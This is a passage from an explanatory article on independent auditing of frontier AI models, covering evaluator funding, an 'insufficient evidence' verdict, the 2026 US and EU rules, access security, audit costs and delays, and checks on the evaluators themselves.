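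Before testing, the evaluator would have to write down the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needed. It would have to justify any later change. The researchers in the laboratory trial with novices similarly registered their main outcome in advance. If the developer refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. Part of the fund would pay for replications and retests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

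Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a permitted finding. They mention Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency didn't provide credible, complete data on time.

A hypothetical example shows how a third verdict, "insufficient evidence", helps. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and evaluators detect it whenever they see the developer's records, but not otherwise. The developers of 15 dangerous models withhold their records, and so do the developers of five harmless models, who want to protect trade secrets. If evaluators can only pass or fail a model, and pass it when they find nothing wrong, 95 models pass and 15 of those are dangerous. If they can also use the third verdict, 75 models pass and all of them are harmless. The 20 models with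 withheld records get the third verdict, which should worry people because 15 of them are dangerous.

This plan is the most complete answer so far to the problem of developers choosing their own examiners, but it is also the furthest from being put into practice. Making companies pay would require legislation, and nobody has yet set up the fund, the arbitrator or the body that would certify evaluators. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, which might benefit if governments adopted the plan.

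### Which rules are binding?

| Rule or pledge | Status in October 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to show compliance with the binding EU AI Act | Signatories give outside evaluators appropriate access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Lets the state approve verification organisations, but no developer has to use one |
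| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require an assessment of very large developers every six months |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary commitments by leading companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged in September 2026 | Voluntary access for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |

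Among the enacted American laws that Kalkar and colleagues list, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an outside audit, starting in 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Connecticut has a voluntary pilot with up to five verification organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. That gives companies a reason both to volunteer and to look for a lenient evaluator.

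The Illinois law and both federal proposals, the FRONTIER AI Act and an earlier discussion draft, deal with catastrophic risks. They wouldn't require a developer to let anyone check a mathematics score or a claim that AI has doubled the speed of its research, unless the claim was part of a risk assessment.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as self-regulation that could devalue independent verification. Companies that sign can say they have an auditor, but nothing in the accord is enforceable.

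Anthropic and OpenAI went further in one respect, pledging to host evaluators with "employee-like" privileges who could examine models before release. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that is setting up an evaluation practice. By mid-October there was a dispute over how much such evaluators could publish, and Anthropic had said only that it would give them "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks". Kalkar and colleagues, whose sources run to early November, describe these arrangements but don't report any evaluation carried out under them.

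An embedded evaluator could inspect the records behind claims such as Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads. But if the company chooses the evaluator and controls what they publish, readers would still have to trust an insider.

### Leaks, costs and delays

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Evaluators who can read a model's probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and researchers have already extracted part of a commercial model this way. A version without safety training could help someone carry out a cyberattack. People who test several companies' models might also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

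Charnock and colleagues reply that the model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators use it remotely. The developer can give them temporary accounts, record everything they do, and show them the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Banks and drug companies already admit inspectors under similar rules. These precautions seem adequate for grey-box access. White-box access is harder to secure because it gives evaluators more ways to reconstruct the model, and some protective tools are still too slow for very large models.

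If evaluators sign strict confidentiality agreements, the public can't check their work. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a shorter statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. That statement is better than a verdict alone, but it wouldn't give another specialist enough detail to repeat the test.

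Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Leading developers release a model about every two months, or six a year. Auditing all six at AAL-1 would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates, which they call very uncertain. By comparison, OpenAI put the cost of an effort like its Navier–Stokes search at $15 million. A small developer might find even one audit expensive, which is why Kalkar and colleagues propose fees on a sliding scale.

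Delay matters more, because twenty business days is nearly half of the two months between releases, and the model may change again before launch. A yearly audit would happen only once every six or so new models. Charnock and colleagues suggest lighter access for minor updates and deeper access for large jumps in ability. This is sensible, but someone has to decide in advance which kind of release each one is.

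A test has to come before release only if the release itself could do harm. If Larkfield claims that its model can solve research problems in combinatorics, outsiders can test the claim a month after launch, provided the same version is still available. Lasting access to old versions would therefore help outsiders test ordinary capability claims without delaying launches, though Larkfield would have to use computing power to keep those versions running.

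### Who would check the auditors?

Money and access won't help without competent people to use them. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the few qualified evaluators and the developers' staff often know each other socially and think alike about which risks matter. Their errors are therefore probably correlated, so hiring a second team from the same circle may add less than it seems.

Part of the common fund would go towards training and grants for newcomers. Kalkar and colleagues also propose certificates for individual evaluators, and licences that cover only specific kinds of work, so that a firm approved to test classroom tutors wouldn't automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking skills. New evaluators would take years to train, and the first of them would presumably learn from the existing ones.

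Making developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluators removes the most obvious route to capture, but a government or people with strong views about AI could still capture an administrator who picks every evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to detect than financial ones, and that they don't yet know how to handle them. Their proposed administrator would be part of the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governance. An independent auditor would check the administrator's accounts every year, and an outside body would approve its budget.

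They also borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, where some of the cases that staff handle are really tests of the staff. An oversight body could add an AI system with known faults to an evaluator's ordinary workload without telling the evaluator. This would calibrate the evaluator, much as Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by sending artificial pulses into them. If the evaluator passed the system, the oversight body would know that the evaluation was faulty, but not whether the cause was bias, haste or lack of skill.
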